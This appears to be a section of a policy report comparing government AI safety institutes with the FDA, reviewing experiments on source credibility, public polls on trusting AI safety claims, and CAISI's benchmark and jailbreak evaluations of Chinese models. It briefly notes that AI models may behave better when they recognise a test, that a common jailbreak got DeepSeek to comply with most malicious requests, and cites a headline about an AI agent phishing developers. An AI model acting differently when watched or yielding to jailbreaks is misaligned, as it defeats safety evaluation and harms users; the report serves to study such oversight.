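AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have official standing, as the FDA does, but neither can legally block the release of an AI model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card that included AISI's record of simulated attacks. "Tested by AISI" means only that a test took place, whereas "approved by the FDA" means that a drug passed. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider an approval system for the most advanced AI models, despite the difficulty of running one.

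The institutes also have no standard test that every model must undergo, equivalent to the well-controlled trial for drugs. An evaluation may last three days or three weeks, with or without access to the model's reasoning, and readers cannot tell which from the institute's name. They have to look for the details or assume that a respected institute would have insisted on good conditions.

The comparison is more mixed on access to data. An AI institute can run its own experiments on the product, sometimes with the safeguards off, while the FDA mostly reviews trials that companies have run. But a drug company has to submit its evidence to get approval, whereas an AI lab can usually choose whether to share records such as the coding tasks behind OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol.

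The FDA also has decades of decisions, including failures such as Vioxx, that people can compare with what happened to patients. The AI institutes are about three years old and have had little time to build such a record. They could also lose public trust quickly, as the CDC did, if people come to see their leaders as political.

Even an AI institute with all the FDA's powers would face a different problem. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who resemble those who will take the drug, whereas safety evaluations of AI models mostly use simulated situations to try to predict harms that are rare or have never happened. If a harm does not occur in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So if a harm never occurred in 54,218 tasks, the number in OpenAI's comparison, its true rate could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks.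 Drug trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason, but a popular AI model may handle millions of tasks a day.

More runs would help only if the tests resembled real use. Unlike a drug, which works the same way inside and outside a trial, an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, and people who want to misuse it will look for weaknesses that the testers missed. Like the plaque scans in the aducanumab trials, most AI safety tests measure something that ought to predict the outcome people care about, and ENGAGE showed that such predictions can fail.

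The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to confirm that clearing plaque helped patients, but OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra after 11 weeks. Few models will stay in use long enough for a study like Biogen's, so an AI institute would have to build its track record by checking, across many models, whether its methods predicted problems.

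## Are officials and scientists less swayed by the source than the public?

Experiments give little sign that names matter less to government analysts and scientific reviewers than to the public, even though analysts and reviewers usually have the report itself and judging it is part of their job. Parents who had to choose between the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics mostly had only the two names to go on.

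### One report, two letterheads

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) reports an experiment on policy analysts in the government of British Columbia. The analysts read summaries of real research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share their income to pay less tax. The research came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but half the analysts read versions with the authors' names randomly switched. Both groups rated each summary on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

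In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein highlights two of the switches in attribution. A text on raising the province's minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage research when credited to the institute. Crediting it to University of Toronto academics raised the odds of a better rating by nearly 300%. A text actually by Toronto economists rated very highly under their names, but crediting it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, lowered the odds of a better rating by 68%.

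Changing only the named source had a large effect on the analysts' ratings. If half of them would have called the Fraser text at least somewhat credible, nearly 80% would have done so under the Toronto name. If 80% would have said the same of the economists' text, about 56% would have done so under the think tank's name.

Doberstein then repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. Doberstein's *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016) reports a total of 701 analysts across the four provinces. The replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), confirmed that analysts find academic research much more credible than research from think tanks or advocacy groups, regardless of its content.

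Analysts were especially doubtful of sources they saw as ideological, which suggests that they were partly judging motives. A think tank whose reports always support its ideology resembles the evaluator that says "safe" whatever the test finds. Doberstein is partly sympathetic, writing that analysts are sorting research "prudently based on their source, but perhaps too strongly". Academics have biases too, and may leave null results unpublished. In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein worries that analysts are giving academics "a free pass".

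### Do officials notice a better study?

Doberstein's analysts might also have responded to better methods, but an experiment that only swaps the source cannot show this. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested how 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, responded to sample size. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers then told the officials the size and location of a real randomised trial of such a programme, and told some of them the result.

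The officials could buy the result with tickets for a prize draw, and on average offered the equivalent of about $36. They offered more for the results of large studies and moved their estimates further towards them. Of those who said they preferred large studies, 59% gave statistical precision as a reason. But rough calculations by Hjort and colleagues suggest that the officials responded to sample size less than Bayesian reasoning would require, and about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

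Other researchers have found officials less attentive to rigour. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) showed the results of academic studies to policymakers, policy practitioners and researchers. Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, which indicate how precise a result is.

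*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,713 people in US local government, most of them staff rather than elected politicians. Participants compared two programmes, each described by 15 features, and said which, if any, they would recommend. When a programme had a large effect rather than none, the chance of a recommendation rose by 28 percentage points. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group raised it by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, and a sample of 5,000 rather than 20 raised it by 3.2 points.

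The officials gave a large effect the same weight whatever method had produced it. They also rated the evaluation as more valid when the effect was larger, although nothing else about it had changed. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. An impressive figure in a system card might similarly make the test behind it look more rigorous.

The Brazilian officials learned only two facts about each study before its result, so they would easily have noticed the sample size, whereas Spohn's participants had to find it among 15 features. But in pilots, Spohn and colleagues saw no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 features and tables with more than 20. A bigger reason for caution is that only 0.7% of the officials Spohn's team emailed took part.

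Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more encouraging experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from one small study or from anecdotes, barely changed it. But the strong message on cash assistance drew on scholarly reviews, while the weak one cited a local news story, so the officials may have been responding partly to the kind of source and not only to the rigour of the evidence.

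In an experiment reported in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) told US state officials that small financial incentives had failed to get more families to open college savings accounts. The officials became less keen on expanding the incentives, but also less keen on policy experiments in general. One possible reason is that they doubted this particular study.

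To test that explanation, Briscese and List (2026) designed a follow-up in which some officials see only the disappointing result of another trial, while others also read why the trial is reliable. They planned to recruit 100 to 300 officials around a conference in June 2026 and do not appear to have published results yet. The reliability information includes the trial's design, its sample size and the prestigious journal that published it, so the experiment will not separate the effect of reputation from that of rigour. Its main outcomes also measure how much officials want further evaluations, which is only indirect evidence of whether they believed the result.

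### An expert's word against a better study

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) varied an endorsement and the quality of the evidence independently. They surveyed 172 people, mostly at workshops on how to evaluate development programmes. The policymakers came from governments in low- and middle-income countries, and the practitioners worked for aid agencies and international organisations. Each person chose repeatedly between two programmes that might raise school enrolment. The table gives the odds ratio for each change.

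| Change | Policymakers | Practitioners |
|---|---:|---:|
| A local expert recommends the programme | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| Randomised trial, not observational study | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Margin of error of 1 point, not 10 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Study from the same country, not another region | 1.36 | 1.73 |

All four effects were statistically significant among practitioners, but only the endorsement and the study's location were significant among policymakers. Multiplying the odds ratios for randomisation and precision gives a rough comparison between a study with both and the expert's endorsement. For policymakers, the two effects are nearly equal, at 1.29 and 1.30. For practitioners, the randomised and precise study multiplies the odds by about 2.4, compared with 1.23 for the endorsement.

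The policymakers' results are too uncertain to show that an endorsement matters more to them than a randomised trial. They made only 431 choices, and the gap between 1.30 and 1.20 could easily be chance. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that policymakers would accept a programme whose effect on enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, but the 95% interval runs from about zero to 11. The only clear difference between the two groups was how much they cared about precision.

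A local expert also differs somewhat from an AI evaluator as a source. The expert may know whether a programme suits the country, which a foreign trial cannot show, however rigorous it is. Some of the endorsement's effect may therefore come from knowledge the study lacked.

### Getting officials to listen and act

Rigour can only count if somebody reads the report, and the identity of the person presenting it affects that too. In *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson (2018) had Spanish-speaking American and Peruvian students contact 2,739 Peruvian officials and offer to demonstrate a website that summarised more than 400 randomised trials. Officials responded far more favourably to the Americans, although all the students were promoting the same website. Neither the student's gender nor telling officials that their colleagues had already accepted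 made a clear difference to how many accepted.

None of the students had done the research, so their nationality was not evidence of its quality. Some officials may have assumed that Americans came from better universities, while others may just have been curious about a foreign visitor. The experiment shows who gets a meeting but doesn't establish whom officials believe.

*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, by García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured whether local politicians in Spain acted on advice. The researchers arranged for think tanks and newspapers of opposing ideologies to send the politicians the same advice. According to Fundación la Caixa, the experiment covered 5,678 municipalities, some of which heard from a foreign university instead, and the advice was to change the town's Wikipedia page in ways that might increase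 tourist spending. Adoption rose by 65% when the sender shared the politicians' ideology, but advice from the opposite side had no such effect.

Canadian analysts had some reason to expect bias from a think tank writing about the minimum wage. The Spanish politicians had less obvious reason to think a newspaper's politics would make it unreliable about Wikipedia. They seem to have used ideology to judge trustworthiness in general, or to have paid more attention to organisations they liked.

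Hjort and colleagues also changed what officials did, but could not tell how much of the change was due to the source. They invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors, chosen at random, to a talk on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. In the control group, 32% of towns were using the letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the talk raised the chance that a mayor's town was using them by 10 percentage points. Researchers from well-known universities had organised the talk with a trusted association of municipalities, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation from these organisers might have worked just as well without the evidence.

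### Reviewers with the whole paper

Scientists reviewing a paper for a journal see the full manuscript and have to write a report on it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested whether the author's name still sways them. Vernon Smith, the 2002 Nobel laureate in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. A journal editor sent the paper to reviewers, naming only Smith, only Inoua or neither as the author.

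The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who had not seen an author's name when they agreed to review the paper. Of those then shown Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those shown no name and 23% of those shown Smith's. Only 10% of the reviewers shown Inoua's name recommended acceptance or minor revisions, compared with 59% of those shown Smith's.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that Smith's name should have mattered little to reviewers who had the whole paper. Reviewers cannot check everything, though, so some deference to Smith may have been reasonable. They may have thought, for instance, that a laureate was less likely to have made a mistake they couldn't see. But they also gave higher ratings under Smith's name to the paper's organisation, figures and tables, which they could see for themselves. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which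 a good impression of the author spreads to everything in the paper.

This was one paper in one field, and its two authors differed in fame about as much as possible. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject it, so its quality was evidently debatable. As in the answering-machine experiment, the name might have mattered less if the paper had been clearly excellent or clearly bad.

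Smith's name also attracted more reviewers. When the invitation named the author, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they agreed were more lenient than those who found out later, which offset some of the disadvantage.

A source's name can sway experts, even though many believe they ignore it or at least should. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge statements by prominent economists, with the attributions assigned at random. The participants agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream figure. Yet 82% had said that one should pay attention only to a statement's content, according to the passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

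### When journals take the names off

A policy change at IOP Publishing, which runs physics journals, gives a better idea of how names affect the review of papers by ordinary authors. Between November 2020 and December 2021, its journals began encouraging authors to remove their names from manuscripts, without checking whether they did. The journals made the change at different times, so Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They analysed 156,015 submissions to 57 journals and grouped them by the first author's citation count.

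| First author's citations | Change in positive reviews | Change in acceptances |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | +2.4% | +5.6% |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8% | −4.6% |
| More than 100 | −1.0% | −2.2% |

The changes for the most-cited authors could be due to chance. All the effects are far smaller than the gap between Smith and Inoua, partly because many authors ignored the encouragement to remove their names. Only 19% of the most-cited authors did so. The figures therefore measure the effect of asking, and hiding every name would probably have had a larger effect. But hiding names completely is difficult. IOP found that about half the manuscripts sent to its journals with compulsory anonymity still contained clues to who wrote them.

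Smirnova and colleagues also describe an accidental experiment that Simcoe and Waguespack studied in 2011. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, sometimes shortened a proposal's list of authors to "et al.", hiding well-known names. Signals of status explained up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates among authors. These proposals differed in quality, so the result comes closer than a source-swap to comparing the influence of the name with that of the work. But it measures only the advantage well-known authors had over others, and quality could still have mattered a great deal among authors of similar standing.

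Government analysts could rate the methods of an AI safety test before learning who ran it. They would still need the name afterwards, to judge whether the evaluator had reported the results honestly.

### Comparing the three audiences

Source-swap experiments allow a rough comparison between audiences, although they cannot show that names matter more than quality. The table gives their results in standard deviations, with the officials' and reviewers' figures converted from odds ratios using a common formula.

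| Audience | Sources compared | Effect |
|---|---|---:|
| Mostly students and the public | Credible and less credible sources, averaged over many experiments | 0.35–0.42 |
| Canadian policy analysts | University of Toronto and Fraser Institute | about 0.75 |
| Canadian policy analysts | University of Toronto and Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives | about 0.63 |
| Finance reviewers | Nobel laureate and unknown researcher | about 1.0 |

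These results don't show that expertise makes people more susceptible to names. The public's figure is an average, while Doberstein chose two striking examples and Huber and colleagues chose two very unequal authors. Extreme contrasts also have large effects on students, as the contrast between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* did at Yale. The outcomes differ too, since the public's figure measures agreement with a message, while the analysts and reviewers rated the work itself. In Kesselheim's factorial study of physicians, replacing a drug company with the NIH had an effect of about 0.36 on the same scale, close to the public's average.

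The audiences may differ more in how they respond to rigour than to the source. Those physicians cared more about the difference between the best and worst trials than about who had funded them, while Spohn's local officials barely distinguished a randomised experiment from a focus group. Training could explain this, as doctors learn to assess trials and most local officials do not. However, the physicians read abstracts with only a few features to compare, and nobody has given the same material to all three audiences while varying both source and rigour.

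Briscese and List ran nearly the same experiment on state officials and on a representative sample of Americans, although they did not vary the source. After learning that the savings incentives had failed, the two groups had very similar views on how to divide public money between expanding programmes and testing them. The officials became less supportive of policy experiments, while the public's support did not change. Working in government had not made the officials better at accepting an unwelcome result, perhaps because they had similar programmes of their own.

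## What do surveys and experiments show about trust in AI safety assurances?

Research on assurances about AI is newer and more limited than research on assurances about drugs, elections or economic policy. Pollsters often ask whom people would trust to test or oversee AI, but few researchers have shown people an assurance about an AI system and measured whether they believed it.

### Whom people say they trust

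Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults. At the time, the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were publicly disputing the safety of a new model. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The government therefore led by about two to one among the minority who had a view. The rest may be easy to sway, since a source's name usually has the most effect on people who know little about a topic and have no opinion of it yet.

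Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Democrats also leaned towards the government, even though the Trump administration was one side of the dispute. Forty-three per cent of respondents thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

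The survey also found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results and 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Respondents judged the two proposals separately, so the figures do not show whether people would rather have a trusted evaluator or see the evidence.

Other polls cover who should run or govern AI, which is a different job from judging whether a model is safe. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a listed arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of the US government or private firms alone.

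Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some respondents may have distrusted every option. People who cared more about monitoring AI leaned towards international bodies. Each extra point on a ten-point importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, raised the odds for the US government by 12%, and lowered them for private firms by 9%. People outside the US also favour international bodies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people preferred international to national governance, and public governance to private self-regulation.

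Companies do better in some polls than in others. In August 2026, Just Capital asked 1,000 US adults who should monitor AI safety (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). A federal agency like the FDA came first with 23%. A coalition of AI industry leaders got 18% overall and 29% among people who use AI every day. People may trust an industry group more than a single company checking its own model, or daily users may think better of the industry.

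### Independent experts or the government?

Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors should do most of the auditing of advanced AI while governments set standards and supervise them, partly because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists. Public opinion seems to support this. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 72% of US adults said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should test its own.

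The three figures add up to 157%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one tester, and at least 20% wanted both independent experts and the government. More respondents wanted independent experts than the government, but the survey doesn't show which tester people would pick if they could have only one, or whose result they would believe if two testers disagreed.

The wording also favours "independent experts" over "the government". Anyone would want an evaluator to be independent and expert, while many people dislike the government for unrelated reasons. AISI's staff could count as either. A question that named AISI and a non-profit such as METR might get a different answer, or most respondents might not recognise the names.

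The government comes much closer to the experts in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that international scientific organisations came first when people said who should determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies a very close second. The institute's fuller analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025) puts independent scientific organisations third and the companies developing AI fourth. In a study of AI certificates, consumers approved of government certifiers most, followed by non-profits and then for-profit firms.

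People can want the state to oversee AI and still doubt its independence. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes a British poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, but 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. A government institute that works closely with AI labs could face the same suspicion.

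### Certificates and labels

The British government commissioned focus groups that came closer to addressing whether the evaluator matters more than the evaluation. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) reports on 35 people who each attended two sessions. It concludes that the organisation vouching for an AI product is at least as important to the public as the process it follows, and advises promoting "the 'who' rather than the 'what'".

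Participants had little interest in the details of how products were tested. They relied on familiar brands, friends' recommendations and symbols such as the padlock on a secure website. For most of them, knowing that an AI product had a certificate was enough, provided that the certifier was independent and expert. People who set these conditions care about rigour at least indirectly, because they expect an expert certifier to test properly.

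How much assurance helped depended on the product's risk. Participants trusted facial recognition on their phones without any assurance. Assurance did not overcome their worries about self-driving cars, and many wanted to see other people use the cars first. They also wanted more detail about the checks on riskier products. A respected name may therefore be least reassuring for the systems that worry people most. However, the groups were small, and nobody showed them a poor test by a respected body or a good one by a company, so the evidence does not fully support the advice to promote the "who".

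Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, tested the idea on a larger sample, with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. They found that certification labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. This is compatible with the focus groups' doubts about self-driving cars, since a label can increase trust and still leave people doubtful.

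*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites another experiment that found no evidence that labels increased trust. The experiment's researchers suggested that labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy, and do little for systems that people strongly trust or distrust.

Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who work with AI or are studying it. The two strongest influences on their trust were the credibility of the body issuing a label and how easy the label was to use. The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves. The labels they saw covered properties such as accuracy and energy use, which customers can check more easily than safety, so self-certification may have seemed less risky than it would for a safety claim.

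### Audits and explanations

A conjoint experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a political science conference, tested how the public views AI audits. Companies gained from being audited, but people valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much more an external audit helps a company's reputation. It also mentions no comparison between thorough and superficial audits.

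Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) give effect sizes in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. They recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups, and each person read 40 short descriptions of AI companies and graded how much they trusted each company. The descriptions varied five features independently, and the analysis used the last 27 grades from each person. The table shows how much the main changes in these features added to the grade.

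| Change in the company | Effect on grade |
|---|---:|
| Explains fully how its AI works, not at all | +1.82 |
| Explains selectively how its AI works, not at all | +0.87 |
| Considers benefits to society and uses customer feedback, not neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international standards, not its own | +0.62 |
| Follows national standards, not its own | +0.47 |
| Its AI copes with many complex environments, not only standard ones | +0.14 |

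Outside standards added about a third as much trust as full explanations did. This shows the value of having someone other than the company write the rules, but the descriptions left out whether anyone checked that the company followed those rules.

Participants read only that a company explained its technology and never saw an explanation, so the large effect of explanations is not evidence that people responded to rigour. Prissé and colleagues conclude that explaining the technology publicly seems to inspire confidence even if people may not understand the explanation. Evidence transparency is a stricter standard because it requires that outsiders can reach their own conclusions. A company could gain much of the trust that Prissé and colleagues measured by publishing a long explanation that gave outsiders no way to check its claims.

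People may still care whether AI works, despite the tiny effect of performance. Even the worst company's technology worked in standard environments, and Prissé and colleagues suspect participants thought this was good enough for their own needs. A company whose AI failed dangerously in ordinary use would surely have lost more than 0.14.

### From preferences to belief

People's preferences about who should run a test poorly predict whether they will believe a particular result. The Dutch psychiatrists mostly distrusted drug-company funding in general, but rated an abstract that disclosed it only slightly lower. Someone who tells Gallup that independent experts should test AI may similarly accept a lab's claim in a news story without wondering who ran the test.

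Polls also seldom ask about rigour. Just Capital came close by asking about a pause or slowdown in AI development that would allow more careful evaluation of each model. 72% supported this, and 55% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, though only 17% said it would increase it a lot. People may be wrong about how they would react. A pause would also cost AI companies money, so it could raise trust by showing that they take safety seriously, whatever the extra testing found.

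No experiment on AI safety claims appears to have varied both the evaluator's identity and the rigour of the evaluation, though some experiments have done part of this. A conjoint experiment by Jaffe and colleagues varied both the auditor and the share of ballots checked, but it was about election audits, not AI. A 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered a message about AI's environmental impact, and whether the news was good or bad, but not the quality of the evidence behind the message.

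### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would be simple to design. Each participant would read a short report concluding that an AI model is safe enough to release. The report would name the tester as the lab that built the model, a non-profit evaluator or a government institute, and would describe either a strong or a weak evaluation. In the strong version, the testers would have had three weeks and access to the model's reasoning, done proper comparison runs and published their full results. In the weak version, they would have had three days and black-box access, run no controls and published only a summary. Each participant would see one of the six combinations and then say whether they believed the claim.

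The number of people needed in each cell to detect a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a change raises the share of believers from 50% to 55%, *n* is about 1,560 per cell, so six cells would need about 9,400 people. In the election audits, replacing local officials with an outside contractor had an effect of only 3.4 points, and an effect that small would take about 3,400 people per cell to detect.

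An experiment within the Verasight survey shows why samples need to be this large. Respondents gave their views on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and a random group was told that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. If about 850 people saw each version, the overall five-point difference could still be due to chance after accounting for the survey's weighting.

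Answering the main question would take fewer people than reliably comparing every pair of cells. Let *L* and *G* be belief in the lab's report and the government institute's report, with *w* and *s* marking the weak and strong versions. The average effect of replacing the lab with the institute is ½[(*Gw* − *Lw*) + (*Gs* − *Ls*)]. The average effect of improving the test is ½[(*Ls* − *Lw*) + (*Gs* − *Gw*)]. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *Gw* − *Ls*. Identity therefore outweighs rigour, for these two evaluators and these two tests, exactly when the institute's weak report is more convincing than the lab's strong one. With about 1,560 people in each of those two cells, the experiment could detect a five-point gap between them.

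Finding out whether a better test helps the institute more than the lab is harder, because it involves four uncertain averages instead of two. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 3,100 people per cell. The Bayesian formula for a "safe" report predicts a larger difference than that. With the earlier example's honesty of 0.5 for the lab and 0.9 for the institute, and detection rates of 60% for the weak test and 90% for the strong one, undecided readers should be this confident that the model is safe:

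| Who ran the test | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---:|---:|
| The lab | 58% | 64% |
| A government institute | 67% | 83% |

The better test adds 6 points for the lab and 16 for the institute. The institute's weak report is also slightly more convincing than the lab's strong one, so identity would outweigh rigour here even if readers were unbiased. To compare real readers with this standard, researchers would have to ask participants beforehand how honest they thought each evaluator was and how often they thought each kind of test would catch a dangerous model. They would also have to record belief as a probability as well as a yes or no.

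Two more groups, given reports with no named evaluator, would show whether the institute's name helps or the lab's name hurts, and would bring the total to about 12,500 people. Researchers could also add reports that conclude the model is dangerous, to test whether readers believe a lab more when its findings count against it. Giving each person several reports would save money, but participants would probably notice what differed between the reports, as the American doctors may have done with funding disclosures.

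An online panel could supply enough members of the public. Officials are much harder to recruit, as Spohn's team found, and there may not be 9,400 experts in AI evaluation in the world. A study of experts would have to show each participant several reports, and it would detect only large effects.

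## How have the findings of government AI institutes been received?

Without such an experiment, the main evidence on AI institutes is how officials, companies and commentators have reacted to their actual findings. Those reactions are hard to interpret because a respected name, good evidence and a convenient conclusion often occur together, and people rarely say which one persuaded them.

### Two institutes with new names

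Britain launched AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name within NIST, its standards agency. In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name to emphasise crime and national security. In June, the US Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it a new mission that included assessing "adversary" AI systems and protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation.

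Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so both depend on agreements. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

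In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee consider voluntary access inadequate, pointing out that it guarantees neither testing before release nor any action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. They call AISI's work "invaluable" but stress that the institute is not a regulator.

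The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reported in August 2026 that the Cabinet Office now oversees AISI, although AISI's website still listed the institute under the science department in October.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

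The gap in ability depended on the task. In scores CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 got 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, DeepSeek V3.1 got 40.0% and GPT-5 got 73.5%.

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and had chosen the benchmarks before seeing the results. The questions in two of them were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on them.

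| Benchmark | Field | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
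| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |

To combine these scores, CAISI adapted a method for marking exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results and rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. CAISI based its estimate of the lag on V4's similarity in ability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

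### Objections to the method and to the judge

The estimate depends partly on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It gave each field equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 was far behind Opus account for half the total. V4 trails Opus by 4.8 points in a plain average and by 7.7 points when the benchmarks are weighted by field. CAISI's choice is still reasonable, because a plain average would count mathematics three times as heavily as hacking.

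CAISI's test methods are also open to objection. It estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the exercises and gave every model the same basic agent software, which may have suited some better than others. To check for mistakes in its setup, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond result.

The held-out benchmarks are harder to assess because outsiders cannot check the questions, which are kept secret so that models cannot memorise the answers. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, itself and had not yet published a detailed description of it. Readers therefore have to rely on CAISI's reputation when judging some of its strongest evidence.

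Some critics object to a US agency judging a Chinese rival at all. Eric Hartford, a developer who works with open-weight models, which anyone can download, called the 2025 report a political attack and stressed that the evaluators had found no hidden malicious code. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that criticism easier by presenting the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

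CAISI's choice of questions also suggests an interest in competition. Its December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, included the model's weak download figures, which have little to do with its capability or safety. The report's political test measured agreement with only one government's talking points. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. These results may matter to users, but they can't show whether American models have political biases.

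However, CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to run than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to include this finding.

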